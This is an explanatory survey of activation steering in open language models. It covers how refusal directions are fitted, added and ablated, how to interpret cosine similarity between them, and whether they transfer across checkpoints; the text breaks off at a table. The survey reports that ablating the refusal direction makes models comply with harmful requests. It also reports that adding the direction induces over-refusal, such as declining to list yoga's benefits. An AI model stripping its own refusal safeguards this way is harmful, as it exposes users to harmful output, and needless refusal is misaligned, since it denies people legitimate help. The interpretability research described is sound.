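# Do steering directions transfer? Cosine overlap, drift and orthogonalised directions across model checkpoints and datasets

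## What a steering direction is and what it means for one to transfer

A steering direction is a vector that changes a language model's behaviour when added to or removed from the model's internal activations. Researchers have fitted such vectors for refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness, sentiment and other traits, often from a few hundred examples and without changing the model's weights. They need access to the activations, so they work with open models, mostly of about 1 to 14 billion parameters.

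Each vector comes from one version of a model and one set of examples. Developers keep training their models after the first release, and two groups that study "refusal" may use quite different prompts. A direction transfers if it still works on a model version or set of examples other than the one it was fitted on.

### The residual stream and the sequence of checkpoints

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then adds two outputs to it. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other from a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which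 works on one position at a time:

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. Each layer only adds to the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them adds its opposite. The same is true of a vector that a researcher adds.

A checkpoint is one saved state of a model's weights. The first is usually the base model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token. It does not follow instructions and may well respond to a question with another question. Developers then fine-tune it on requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning) and often on human preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a separate reward model on those preferences and optimise the language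 model against it; direct preference optimisation needs no reward model. The result is a chat or instruct model. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it again for a special purpose, which produces another checkpoint. Steering does not change the weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting one path through it.

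Llama-3.1-8B is the base model for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose fine-tuning data Meta has not disclosed, and Tülu-3-8B, whose data are public. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) use this pair to study how the choice of examples affects a refusal direction.

Direct transfer means using a direction on a second checkpoint or dataset without refitting it. Across checkpoints, it matters whether both descend from the same model. The residual stream has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B, so a vector from one is the wrong length to add to the other. Mistral 7B also has 4,096 entries, but its developers trained it separately from Llama, so an entry in one model need not correspond to the same entry in the other. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steers four models from three families, so it fits every direction separately on each model.

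### Fitting a direction, adding it and removing it

The usual way to fit a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects a set D⁺ of examples with the behaviour and a set D⁻ without it, runs the model on both, and records the activation h(x) at one layer and one token position. The direction is

v = mean of h(x) over D⁺ − mean of h(x) over D⁻

The formula does not specify what the two sets should contrast. Some researchers compare harmful requests with harmless ones. Bodin and colleagues sort their examples by whether the recorded answer refuses or complies. Raj uses contrastive activation addition, a method that gives the model the same prompt with two opposed answers and reads the activation at the answer. The direction produced by any of these methods can be called a refusal direction.

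Activation addition puts a multiple of the vector into the stream during generation:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the shift, and a negative α reverses its direction. With α = 1, the shift equals the difference between the two means, so an activation at the mean of D⁻ moves to the mean of D⁺. Adding the vector tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request. A refusal would not show that the model normally refuses through the same mechanism, since a large shift may produce the same output in some other way.

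Directional ablation removes the component of the activation along the direction. With r̂ = v/‖v‖, the same direction scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

The dot product h·r̂ measures how far the activation extends along r̂. Ablation subtracts this component, which makes the dot product zero. This tests necessity, because if the model stops refusing requests that it used to refuse, those refusals depended on something along r̂. But ablation also removes the part of any other direction that overlaps with r̂, so a positive result does not prove that r̂ alone was responsible for the refusals.

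Subtracting v is a third operation. Unlike ablation, which barely changes activations that have almost no component along v, subtraction moves every activation by the same amount. It can therefore push activations for ordinary prompts to values the model rarely produces.

### The refusal result of 2024

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made refusal the standard case. Earlier researchers had steered refusal with a vector built from multiple-choice questions. That vector changed the model's choice between fixed answers but, as Arditi and colleagues note, had little effect on longer free text.

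"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studies 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the paper takes 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computes the difference in mean activation between the two sets at every layer and at every token of the chat template that follows the user's instruction. Each difference is a candidate direction. The paper tests the candidates on a small separate set of prompts and keeps the one whose removal lowers refusal most, provided that adding it also induces refusal and that removing it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. It excludes the layers closest to the output, where a vector might merely block the first word of a stock refusal. The selected layer is about a quarter of the way through one model and more than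 three quarters of the way through another, so each refusal direction belongs to a particular layer, which the search also selects.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a separate benchmark, and ablating the direction reduced refusals. For Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a second model judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. The two final figures differ because some answers neither refuse nor contain anything harmful, and counting refusal phrases cannot distinguish these from real compliance. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because it said the information could be dangerous.

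Ablation had small side effects. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed within noise of the originals, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Subtraction reduced refusal about as well but harmed other behaviour more. When Arditi and colleagues measured how well Llama-3 8B predicted its own ordinary answers, the loss (lower is better) was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction.

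Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. For these interventions and prompts, the claim has good support across a wide range of models. They are more careful about what the direction is, saying that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" as easily as for refusal. They also describe the work as an existence proof and grant that their extraction method is probably not the best one. Later research has found more than one refusal direction in a single model.

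The main experiment fitted and tested each direction on the same checkpoint, so it doesn't test transfer between checkpoints. It does test a mild form of transfer between datasets, because the harmful test prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used to compute the direction, with the overlap filtered out. But both collections consist of plainly harmful instructions, so a direction that works on both might still fail on borderline requests.

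### Three meanings of transfer

Suppose a researcher fits a direction v_A on checkpoint A, then uses the same prompts to fit v_B on a later checkpoint B. "The direction transfers" can then mean at least three things, each measured differently.

The first is geometric, meaning that v_A and v_B point the same way. We measure this with cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Computing it requires only the two fitted vectors, with no intervention on either model.

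In a second sense, v_A transfers if it still works for readout, meaning that it can detect the behaviour in B. To test this, the researcher runs B on new prompts, projects its activations onto v_A, and checks whether prompts with the behaviour still score higher than those without it. The signal can weaken a good deal before this test fails. In *Angular Steering* (2025), the projection onto a refusal direction peaks at an intermediate depth and then shrinks, but it still separates harmful from harmless prompts in the deep layers.

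Third, a researcher can test the causal effect by adding v_A to B's activations, or ablating it from them, and measuring whether B behaves differently. People who want to use a steering vector mostly care about this effect, which also takes the most work of the three to establish.

Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the next. A variable can be easy to read off the activations and play no part in what the model does. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that fixing the activity of the single neuron most selective for a concept made the output worse without making the concept appear, whereas a direction spread over many neurons did steer the text. Similarly, a chat model's refusal direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts in its base model, but the base model does not refuse anything, so there is no refusal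 to remove.

Geometric similarity is also only loosely related to causal effect. Raj took pairs of behaviours within one model, computed the cosine between their directions, and then steered with one direction while measuring the other behaviour. The cosine's correlation with this crossover effect was statistically significant but modest. The experiment compared two behaviours in one checkpoint, not one behaviour in two checkpoints, so the strength of the relation may differ for transfer between checkpoints. The result is still a reason to measure the causal effect directly.

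Even a causal test of transfer needs a stated outcome. Raj scored behaviour by the probability the model gave to one of two fixed answers, and settings that scored well carried over unevenly to free text. The same vector could therefore count as transferring between two checkpoints on one outcome but not on another.

### Why strength has to match

Researchers normally judge the effect of v_A on checkpoint B against a baseline, such as the effect of the refitted v_B on B, of v_A on checkpoint A, or of a random vector. The comparison is fair only if the interventions are equally strong, and the coefficient α alone does not determine their strength.

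Papers report the steering coefficient α as a multiple of either the original difference-in-means vector or a version scaled to length one. With α = 1, an original vector of length 6 pushes the activations twice as far as one of length 3, but the two push equally far if both are first scaled to length one. Bodin and colleagues work with vectors of length one and convert their results to the other convention. Their original vectors, built from different datasets and selections of examples, had lengths between 2.8 and 5.9 on Tülu-3-8B. For each vector, they recorded the lowest strength at which the model began to refuse the median prompt in a set of harmless but alarming-looking requests. This threshold varied little between vectors when measured in steps of fixed length. As a multiple of the original vector, it ranged from about 0.7 to 2.5, mostly because the vectors differed in length. Without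 the rescaling, the longer vectors would have looked more efficient just because they were longer.

According to *Angular Steering*, activation norms in the residual stream grow exponentially with depth, and at different rates even for models of the same family. A steering vector of fixed length is therefore much larger relative to the activations at an early layer than at a later one. Growth rates can also differ between checkpoints with a common parent. Bodin and colleagues found that, between the same two layers, the median activation norm grows by 36% in Tülu-3-8B and by 14% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

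The common remedy is to express strength as a fraction of the activation's own length. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average norm of the unsteered stream at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / (average ‖h‖)

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the push at each token by the norm of that token's activation. The two versions agree closely unless the norms vary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports fairly concentrated norms in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models and much more variation in Gemma, so the choice matters more in Gemma. The dose also depends on which tokens receive the push. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at all positions, while Bodin and colleagues add theirs only at the last token of the prompt and at each generated token.

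Comparing steering at unmatched strengths can produce a false finding. Across Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues found that adding the raw vector once displaced the residual stream by 12% to 27% of its length, with no clear relation to model size. In a standard analysis using raw units, steering appeared to become steadily more effective as models got larger. After they matched the strength and chose the layer and dose on separate concepts, steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero (a slope of +0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73). The false trend depended on the raw units, the way they scored the effect, and the fixed choice of layer and dose, and correcting any one of these removed it.

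Comparing two directions at a single matched strength may still mislead, because the effect is not proportional to strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability that a steered text expresses the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. At the flat ends, two unequal directions look alike, and on the steep part, a small difference in strength can be mistaken for a large difference in quality. Wu and colleagues measure how strongly the model prefers the target concept over a control concept, and find that the effect rises and then falls as strong steering degrades the output. Comparing directions over a range of strengths avoids most of these problems.

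Ablation has no coefficient, and the length of the fitted vector does not matter because the formula uses only r̂. The amount removed still varies between checkpoints, since it equals |h·r̂|, the size of the activation's component along the direction. If ablating an old direction has little effect on a new checkpoint, the new activations may have almost no component along it, or they may have a large one that the checkpoint does not use for refusal. The projections from the readout test can distinguish these cases.

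## How to read a cosine similarity between two fitted directions

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a cosine of 0.9 to about 26 degrees. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so at a cosine of 0.5 the share is only a quarter.

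A cosine of 0.5 between two fitted directions may be close to the highest value that two noisy fits could reach, or it may be what the same fitting procedure would give for two unrelated behaviours.

### The value for unrelated directions

Two random vectors in a space with d dimensions are almost perpendicular when d is large. If both have length one, their cosine similarity is their dot product, which is a sum of d products, each with mean zero and variance 1/d². The sum has variance 1/d, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) also derives this result. For d = 4096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and roughly 95% of random pairs have a cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.03.

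By this standard a cosine of 0.1 is six standard deviations from zero. But fitted directions are not random draws from the whole space. Activations vary much more along some axes than along others, and so do the differences between their means. If the variances along the main axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, unrelated vectors with the same spread have cosines with a standard deviation of about 1/√k, where

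k = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This k, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of axes that carry most of the variation. If k were 40 in a stream of 4,096 entries, unrelated directions would commonly have cosines of 0.16, ten times the textbook value. Differences in topic, length or format between prompt sets can add overlap unrelated to the behaviour.

Measures that compare whole networks can also have a baseline well above zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, a 2026 paper on image networks, compared activations from deliberately mismatched images as a control. Bures similarity was still between 0.264 and 0.294, and it reached 0.383 between a trained network and an untrained one. Linear CKA stayed below 0.06 between trained and untrained networks, so zero was a reasonable baseline for it but not for Bures similarity.

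### The noise ceiling

The highest cosine similarity we can expect also depends on the data. A fitted direction is an average over a limited number of prompts, so sampling error keeps two fits of the same direction on different prompts from agreeing perfectly. Statisticians have long corrected correlations for this. The usual formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to language model evaluations, gives the expected observed correlation as the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. A measurement's reliability is its correlation with an independent repeat.

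The version below, for directions fitted on checkpoints A and B, is plain arithmetic rather than a published result. Write the fitted direction as v_A = a + e_A, where a is what an unlimited supply of prompts would give and e_A is the sampling error. In a high-dimensional space the error is nearly perpendicular to a, and also to the error of an independent fit. Two independent refits on A then agree at a cosine of about

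ρ_A = ‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖e_A‖²)

and ρ_B is the same quantity for B, whose direction is v_B = b + e_B. Between v_A and v_B the errors drop out of the dot product, but they still add to the lengths:

cos(v_A, v_B) ≈ (a · b) / √((‖a‖² + ‖e_A‖²)(‖b‖² + ‖e_B‖²)) = cos(a, b) · √(ρ_A ρ_B)

Even if a and b point exactly the same way, the expected cosine between their fitted versions is only √(ρ_A ρ_B), the noise ceiling. Suppose refits on A have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, but refits on B only 0.60. The ceiling is √0.576, or about 0.76. An observed cosine of 0.50 then implies a true cosine of about 0.50/0.76 = 0.66, so the true directions differ by about 49 degrees rather than the 60 degrees between the fitted ones.

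For difference-in-means directions, the ceiling depends on the number of prompts and on how far apart the two classes are. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, which calls the ceiling a "noise floor", gives a formula for the cosine between fits on two disjoint halves of the data:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = n s² / d

Here n is the total number of prompts per class before splitting, and s is the distance between the class means divided by the within-class standard deviation of each coordinate. Because s is squared, it has a large effect. In simulations with 512 prompts per class and 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the directions fitted on the two halves was 0.97 for s = 30, 0.76 for s = 10 and 0.22 for s = 3.

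Varshney measured separations of 33 to 61 at six depths in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Directions fitted on the two halves of the prompts had cosine similarities of 0.978 to 0.994, so the contrast between plainly harmful and harmless requests gives a very stable direction in this model. The result covers only one small model and one pair of datasets, and a subtler contrast, such as hedged against confident answers, may not separate as well.

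In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality traits and found that steering worked more reliably where the activation differences of individual training examples pointed in similar directions. When the differences agree, their average also settles with fewer examples, so the ceiling can differ between behaviours fitted on the same number of prompts. One way to check whether a vector has settled is to compare it with a reference vector fitted on a much larger sample. The cosine between them overstates the ceiling a little, because the reference has less error than the vector under test. If the reference had no error and were independent of the smaller sample, a cosine of 0.9 with it would imply a cosine of only 0.81 between two independent fits of the smaller size.

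A split-half cosine, by contrast, understates the reliability of the full-sample direction, because each half contains only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts a split-half value r to the full sample size, so 0.60 becomes 0.75. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes this method for neural recordings, along with a second method that estimates the noise from the variance across repeated trials. The equivalent of the second method for a steering direction is to estimate the squared error from the variance within each class and subtract it from the squared length of the fitted vector. Varshney does this when measuring s. In a simulation with 2,048 dimensions and 256 prompts per class, the uncorrected estimates were 5.00 for a true separation of 3 and 4.03 for a true separation of 0.5, so noise made up most of the vector's squared length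 in both cases.

Fitting the two directions on disjoint halves of the prompts avoids a bias from shared data, which raises the cosine even when both directions are pure noise. In that case, a direction fitted on half the prompts has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction fitted on all of them, and directions fitted on two bootstrap samples of the same prompts have a cosine of about 0.5. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) describes a similar bias in brain data. If each participant is included in the group average used for comparison, the ceiling for n participants approaches 1/√n on pure noise.

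The formula for the ceiling also assumes that the errors in v_A and v_B are independent. They usually are not, because researchers tend to run the same prompts through both checkpoints, and any peculiarity of those prompts affects both directions. The observed cosine can then exceed the calculated ceiling. Fitting v_A on one half of the prompts and v_B on the other makes the errors independent, but each fit is noisier because it uses fewer prompts.

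Varshney's main experiment shows why a high cosine needs this context. It compares the refusal direction of the Qwen model with those of quantised copies, which store the weights in fewer bits, using the same 89 prompts per class throughout. The cosine was 0.9999 for the 8-bit copy and 0.9647 for the 4-bit copy. Within the 4-bit copy, directions fitted on two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 between splits, so 0.9647 was more than two standard deviations too low for noise alone. The shared prompts should raise the true ceiling further, so the finding of a real rotation is conservative. Varshney also argues that the cosine of 0.996 that Chhabra and Khalili reported in 2025 for a compressed Llama-2-7B does not establish that the refusal direction survived compression, because they gave no sample size.

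Comparing a cosine with its ceiling at each layer can also help show where two directions start to differ. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the direction for "missed cases cost more" with the direction for "false alarms cost more". In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine stayed close to its ceiling for the first 30 layers and then fell to around 0.8. The drop suggests that the model starts to distinguish the two instructions there, although 0.8 would still look like strong agreement without the ceiling for comparison.

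### Two directions with the same control set

Researchers often fit several directions against one set of benign prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) do this for most of their 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, so that differences between the directions come from the prompts to be refused. But the shared set also makes the directions overlap.

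The size of this effect again follows from plain arithmetic, not from a published result. Let p and q be the mean activations on two sets of prompts with some behaviour, and c the mean on the shared benign set. The two directions are p − c and q − c, and their dot product is

(p − c) · (q − c) = ½ (‖p − c‖² + ‖q − c‖² − ‖p − q‖²)

Suppose the three means are all the same distance L apart, forming an equilateral triangle. Both directions then have length L and their dot product is L²/2, so the cosine is exactly 0.5, corresponding to the 60-degree angle at c. Here p and q are no closer to each other than either is to the benign mean c, and the overlap comes entirely from subtracting c from both.

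Noise alone can also produce a cosine of about 0.5. If all three sets come from the same distribution and have the same size, their means differ only by sampling errors e_p, e_q and e_c, each with a squared length of about N. The directions are then e_p − e_c and e_q − e_c. Their dot product is about N because only the shared error e_c contributes. Each direction has a squared length of about 2N, so the cosine is about N/2N = 0.5.

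If the control set has m times as many prompts as each of the other sets, the cosine from noise alone falls to 1/(m + 1), or 0.2 for m = 4. A larger control set doesn't lower the cosine in the equilateral case, where c differs systematically from p and q. The same noise problem arises in policy evaluation, where several states that pass a law may share the same comparison states. *Shared Control Individuals in Health Policy Evaluations* (2023) models the resulting correlation between estimates and predicts that it will be smaller with ten control states than with three.

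The directions fitted by Joad and colleagues typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Those values alone do not show that the directions share a refusal component, since using the same controls for each direction could produce them. With only 32 prompts per class, sampling error also affects the cosines.

Separate controls remove the artefact. With controls c₁ and c₂ the directions are p − c₁ and q − c₂, and

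(p − c₁) · (q − c₂) = ½ (‖p − c₂‖² + ‖q − c₁‖² − ‖p − q‖² − ‖c₁ − c₂‖²)

If all four means are equally far apart, the terms cancel and the cosine is 0. It is also about 0 if the means differ only by independent noise. But c₁ and c₂ must be different kinds of prompts, each matched to its own behaviour set in topic, length and format. If they are two random halves of one benign pool, their sampling errors are independent but they still share whatever is peculiar to that pool, so the cosine in the equilateral case is still 0.5.

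The quality of the control prompts also matters. Varshney's first set of harmless prompts included instructions such as "Summarize the given passage" without the passage. The model apologised and asked for the text, and a phrase-matching classifier counted this as refusal. After Varshney removed these prompts, the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 0.375 to 0.05. The measured separation fell at three early layers, in one case from 40.9 to 34.3, and rose at three later ones. Varshney had expected the faulty prompts to lower it at every layer.

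### Layers, shared components and length

Any two vectors with the same number of entries have a cosine, whether or not the comparison makes sense. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, but an entry may play different roles early and late in the network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that comparing directions from two layers requires some map between the layers, and that researchers usually assume the entries correspond. The phrase "the refusal direction of this model" can hide which layer and token position the direction came from. Joad and colleagues steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 16 but ablate with settings chosen at layer 12 and a different token. A comparison between checkpoints should hold both layer and token position fixed, even if another layer steers best in the second checkpoint.

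Components common to all activations can also inflate a cosine. Suppose two activations each consist of a shared mean plus a remainder one third as long. Even if the remainders are perpendicular to each other and to the mean, the cosine is 9/10. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which ranks candidate descriptions of neurons, adding a constant to the activations cut the cosine method's score from 99.07% to 0.93%. The other measures' scores did not change, including that of correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting the mean.

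A difference in means cancels any constant common to the two classes, so it avoids the simplest form of this problem, but it does not cancel a few very large coordinates that vary between prompts. If one coordinate has the same sign in both directions and accounts for 80% of the squared length of each, it alone contributes 0.8 to the cosine. Recomputing the cosine without the largest coordinates is a quick way to check for this.

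Cosine similarity also leaves out length. If a direction keeps its orientation but shrinks to a tenth of its size, its cosine with the original is still 1. Ablation is unaffected because it depends only on orientation, but adding the vector without rescaling it now shifts activations by only a tenth as much. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) therefore reports the length of each refusal direction, divided by the average activation norm at that layer, as well as cosines between checkpoints.

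Readouts can hide the same kind of change. AUROC, a common metric, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. When Varshney simulated a detector whose scores all shifted by a constant, AUROC stayed at 0.804, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss, but only 17% to 37% when the signal itself had weakened. Regressing the new scores on the old ones can distinguish a shift from a weaker signal.

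### The choice of inner product

A cosine similarity is computed from an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product treats all coordinates alike, so rescaling one coordinate can change the cosine. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine becomes 0.8.

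Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training does not determine which coordinates are right, at least at the model's output. There the model computes the dot product of its final representation λ of the text with a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary, and these dot products determine the word probabilities. Replacing every γ with Mγ and every λ with the inverse transpose of M times λ, for any invertible matrix M, leaves all the probabilities unchanged but generally changes the cosines between concept directions.

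Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product with a meaning. They require concepts that can vary independently, such as male or female and English or French, to be perpendicular. On the further assumption that such concepts are unrelated across randomly chosen words, they arrive at

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. This "causal inner product" is one member of a family that meets the conditions, and they choose it for simplicity. On LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular, with larger values for related concepts such as pairs of languages. Steering from male to female made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting capitalisation.

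Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence for this choice, however. Golechha and colleagues applied the same transformation, known as whitening, to related later work and found that joy and sadness also came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Random lists of unrelated words did too, as did concepts in untrained word vectors. Whitening spreads vectors so evenly that almost any two directions look unrelated. This objection does not affect the steering result, but that result concerns only the final layer. Park and colleagues do not cover the intermediate layers, where researchers fit most steering directions.

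For checkpoints with a common parent, the ordinary dot product is a workable convention. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and coordinates, so it makes sense to compare the two vectors entry by entry. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but they want to see it hold across training runs before anyone generalises. They also warn against treating a difference in means and the weights of a linear classifier as the same kind of object when comparing them. Under a change of coordinates M, the difference in means is multiplied by M and the classifier weights by the inverse transpose of M, so their cosine depends even more directly on the choice of inner product. A researcher can repeat the comparison after whitening the activations, provided the same transformation is applied to the baselines.

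### Baselines to report beside a cosine

Refitting a direction on resampled data shows how high a cosine similarity sampling noise allows. The most useful way to do this is to split the prompts into disjoint halves many times, separately for each checkpoint, fit a direction on each half, and report the average cosine between halves and its spread. Varshney advises measuring this within the second model instead of reusing the first model's value, because the change under study may also make the direction noisier. The number of prompts, the dimension and the class separation should be reported with the result.

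Refitting both directions on shuffled labels shows how similar they would be if the labels had nothing to do with the behaviour. For two checkpoints, each prompt should get the same random label on both. A lightly fine-tuned model has activations close to its parent's on every prompt, so even a meaningless split may produce a high cosine between them. If shuffled labels give 0.9, a cosine of 0.9 for refusal is no higher than a random split would produce. For two datasets that share controls, the shuffle should pool all three sets of prompts and divide them at random into three new groups, one of which again serves as the control for both directions. Shuffling each pair of sets independently gives a value near zero because the two directions no longer share controls, and so it hides the similarity that sharing them creates.

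Even a correct shuffle cannot reproduce a systematic peculiarity of the control set. To check for one, a researcher can fit a direction for an unrelated behaviour using the same controls, for example by contrasting requests for poetry with the benign prompts used for refusal. If the poetry direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the refusal direction, a cosine of 0.50 for a second refusal dataset is little evidence that the two datasets share a refusal-specific direction. Across checkpoints, the cosine between the old and new poetry directions indicates how much of any change is specific to refusal.

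Random directions are the easiest baseline to beat. Drawing them with the same covariance as the activations makes the baseline more informative, because the model's activations vary mostly along a limited number of axes.

If a cosine falls within the range of the refits, the researcher can report that they detected no movement. Varshney uses "preservation" only for the result of a formal equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance. With 89 prompts per class, the comparison with the 4-bit copy could not have detected a drop of less than about 0.01 below the split-half value.

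## Using one checkpoint's direction on another

In a transfer experiment, the donor checkpoint supplies the direction and the recipient checkpoint receives it. Direct transfer has worked well for some behaviours and pairs of checkpoints and hardly at all for others. With some pairs, it works from one checkpoint to the other but not in reverse.

### Why a copied direction can work

The coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary to a large extent. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models normalise the stream before each attention block and MLP: they divide it by its root-mean-square size and multiply each entry by a learned gain. Suppose we rotate the whole stream of such a model, by multiplying the token embeddings and everything the layers write by an orthogonal matrix Q. Such a matrix preserves lengths and angles, so the root-mean-square size stays the same. If W is a matrix that reads from the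 stream and G the diagonal matrix of gains, we replace WG by WGQᵀ, and then

(W G Qᵀ)(Q x) = W G x

After the rotation Q, every layer computes what it did before and the model gives the same probabilities for every text, but its refusal direction changes from r to Qr. For a random Q, r and Qr are almost perpendicular, so ablating r in the rotated model would remove an arbitrary direction instead of the refusal direction.

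Two models trained from different random weights are in a similar position. But a fine-tune starts in its parent's coordinates, and further training is unlikely to rotate the whole residual stream, because a pure rotation leaves the outputs unchanged and so doesn't reduce the training loss. A vector copied from parent to fine-tune, or between two fine-tunes of one parent, is therefore at least in the right coordinate system.

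That makes transfer possible but does not guarantee it. Fine-tuning may have moved the behaviour to another direction, or the recipient checkpoint may represent the same distinction without that distinction affecting its output.

### Refusal directions taken from chat models to base models

Arditi and colleagues provided the earliest evidence that a refusal direction transfers between checkpoints. They found that a chat model's direction already separated harmful from harmless prompts in its base model. They still shared the common assumption that fine-tuning produces refusal itself. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on three base models in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* and found it was wrong. Given 100 harmful instructions, the base models refused 48% on average and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

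A base model needs a prompt that looks like a conversation. Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its chat version's template. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so Kissane and colleagues altered the speaker labels slightly. For LLaMA 1 7B they used plain labels for user and assistant, and left out the opening text that its chat version, Vicuna 7B, normally receives. That text describes a helpful and polite assistant, which the base model might have imitated. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's answers considerably, so the 48% is a rough figure. They also counted only answers that open with a stock refusal phrase, which probably misses some refusals.

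Kissane and colleagues fitted refusal directions on 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, once in each base model and once in its chat version, and applied both to the base model. Adding the direction raised refusals to over 88% of harmful requests and made the base models refuse harmless ones too. The answers produced with the two directions differed slightly in wording. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, ablating the direction removed nearly all refusals. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

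LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. Adding a direction still induced refusal, but the base model's own direction often produced an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to help. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing. Ablating the direction fitted on Vicuna stopped Vicuna from refusing, but ablating the one fitted on LLaMA did not.

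One explanation is the training data. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Qwen and Gemma base models came later and may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT answers posted online. Kissane and colleagues do not claim to have shown this, since LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model. They also could not rule out a reader's suggestion that the newer "base" models might have had some safety training before release. They tested Pythia 12B, whose training data is well documented, and it refused 13% of the harmful requests. So some refusal does come from pre-training, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the pre-training data of the two models that show transfer most clearly.

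### Refusal directions taken from base models to chat models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer the other way, on larger sets of prompts. They fitted each direction on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, used Arditi and colleagues' procedure to choose the layer and token position, and tested on 100 prompts of each kind. They used Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, as well as Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct version of it, and the supervised fine-tune (SFT) that precedes the final Tülu 3 model.

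How well a borrowed direction works depends on what the recipient's own direction can do. The normalised gain expresses this as a fraction:

normalised gain = (score with donor's vector − score with no vector) / (score with own vector − score with no vector)

A value of 1 means the borrowed vector works as well as the recipient's own, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it moves the score the wrong way. The table applies this formula to the refusal rates that Du and colleagues report. Ablation is meant to lower refusal of harmful requests, and addition is meant to raise refusal of harmless ones.

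| Donor → recipient | Intervention | No vector | Own vector | Donor's vector | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base → Instruct | ablation | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
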